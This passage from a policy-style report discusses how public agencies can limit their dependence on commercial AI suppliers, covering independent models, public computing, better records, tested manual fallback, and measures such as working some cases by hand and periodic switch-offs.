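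Governments can also put pressure on suppliers. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court, which later decided to move to open-source office software from Germany. An agency whose AI supplier reads all its case files would have more to lose than access to email. Roux (2026) reports in *Frontier AI risks should be addressed in EU finance supervision, watchdog warns* that the European Systemic Risk Board wants the EU to build up its expertise and "strategic autonomy" in frontier AI.

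### Remedies and how far they have got

Most of the proposed remedies exist in some form, but usually for somebody other than the overseer.

| Remedy | What it guards against | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Independent models | The overseer and the firm making the same mistakes | Swiss public institutions released an open model, Apertus, in 2025 |
| Public computing | A supplier raising prices or withdrawing service | Britain and the EU run public supercomputers, mainly for researchers and companies |
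| Records fit for legal findings | Disputes that ordinary logs can't settle | Janssen has designed an experiment but not yet reported results |
| Tested manual fallback | A tool that fails or that people no longer trust | Financial firms must test their continuity plans, and hospitals have had to work on paper after cyberattacks |

Apertus shows that public institutions can train a language model on a public supercomputer and publish how they did it. The model is much less capable than the best commercial models, which limits its use in catching their subtler errors. An agency could still use it to check a commercial model's answers in routine cases, such as whether an application is complete. The agency would have to confirm that the two models make different mistakes.

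Better records would help people judge an AI system's work afterwards. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not expressly require the details about authority and timing that Janssen considers necessary. A company could also enter false information, so investigators would still have to check the records against other evidence.

The hardest tests of manual fallback have come in emergencies. When criminals attacked Ireland's health service with ransomware in May 2021, it shut down its computer systems nationwide and hospitals went back to pen and paper. Staff kept urgent care going but cancelled many appointments, and restoring the systems took more than four months. Nurses could write notes by hand because they knew what the notes should contain, but an examiner who has only approved AI summaries might not know how to start an examination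 without them.

Restarting is a separate problem. The DFSA calls the goal "trusted recovery", which means knowing that identities, data and transaction records are correct before relying on them again. If an AI agent fails halfway through a thousand cases, staff need to know which letters it sent and which payments it stopped.

The time an AI tool saves is also a rough measure of how much an agency depends on it. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 simple cases a year, each taking six minutes with AI and four hours without it. The tool cuts the work from 40,000 hours to 1,000, so the agency can move about 24 people to other jobs. If the tool fails for a year, the agency needs those 24 people back, and they must still be able to handle cases without AI.

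It could keep some of that capacity by having staff handle a random 5 percent of the cases without AI. This would raise the total from 1,000 hours to 2,950, which is still 93 percent less than doing everything by hand. The 500 manual cases would keep staff in practice, and running the tool on the same cases would show how often its answers differed from theirs. Staff would have to finish each case before seeing the tool's answer, or automation bias would distort the comparison.

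Agencies could also plant known errors among the tool's results and count how many of them reviewers catch. Airports already do this by inserting false images of weapons into baggage scans. Finally, an agency could switch the tool off for a few days each year and record what share of essential work its staff complete. If that share falls from one year to the next, the agency is becoming more dependent on the tool, even if it has a written fallback plan.
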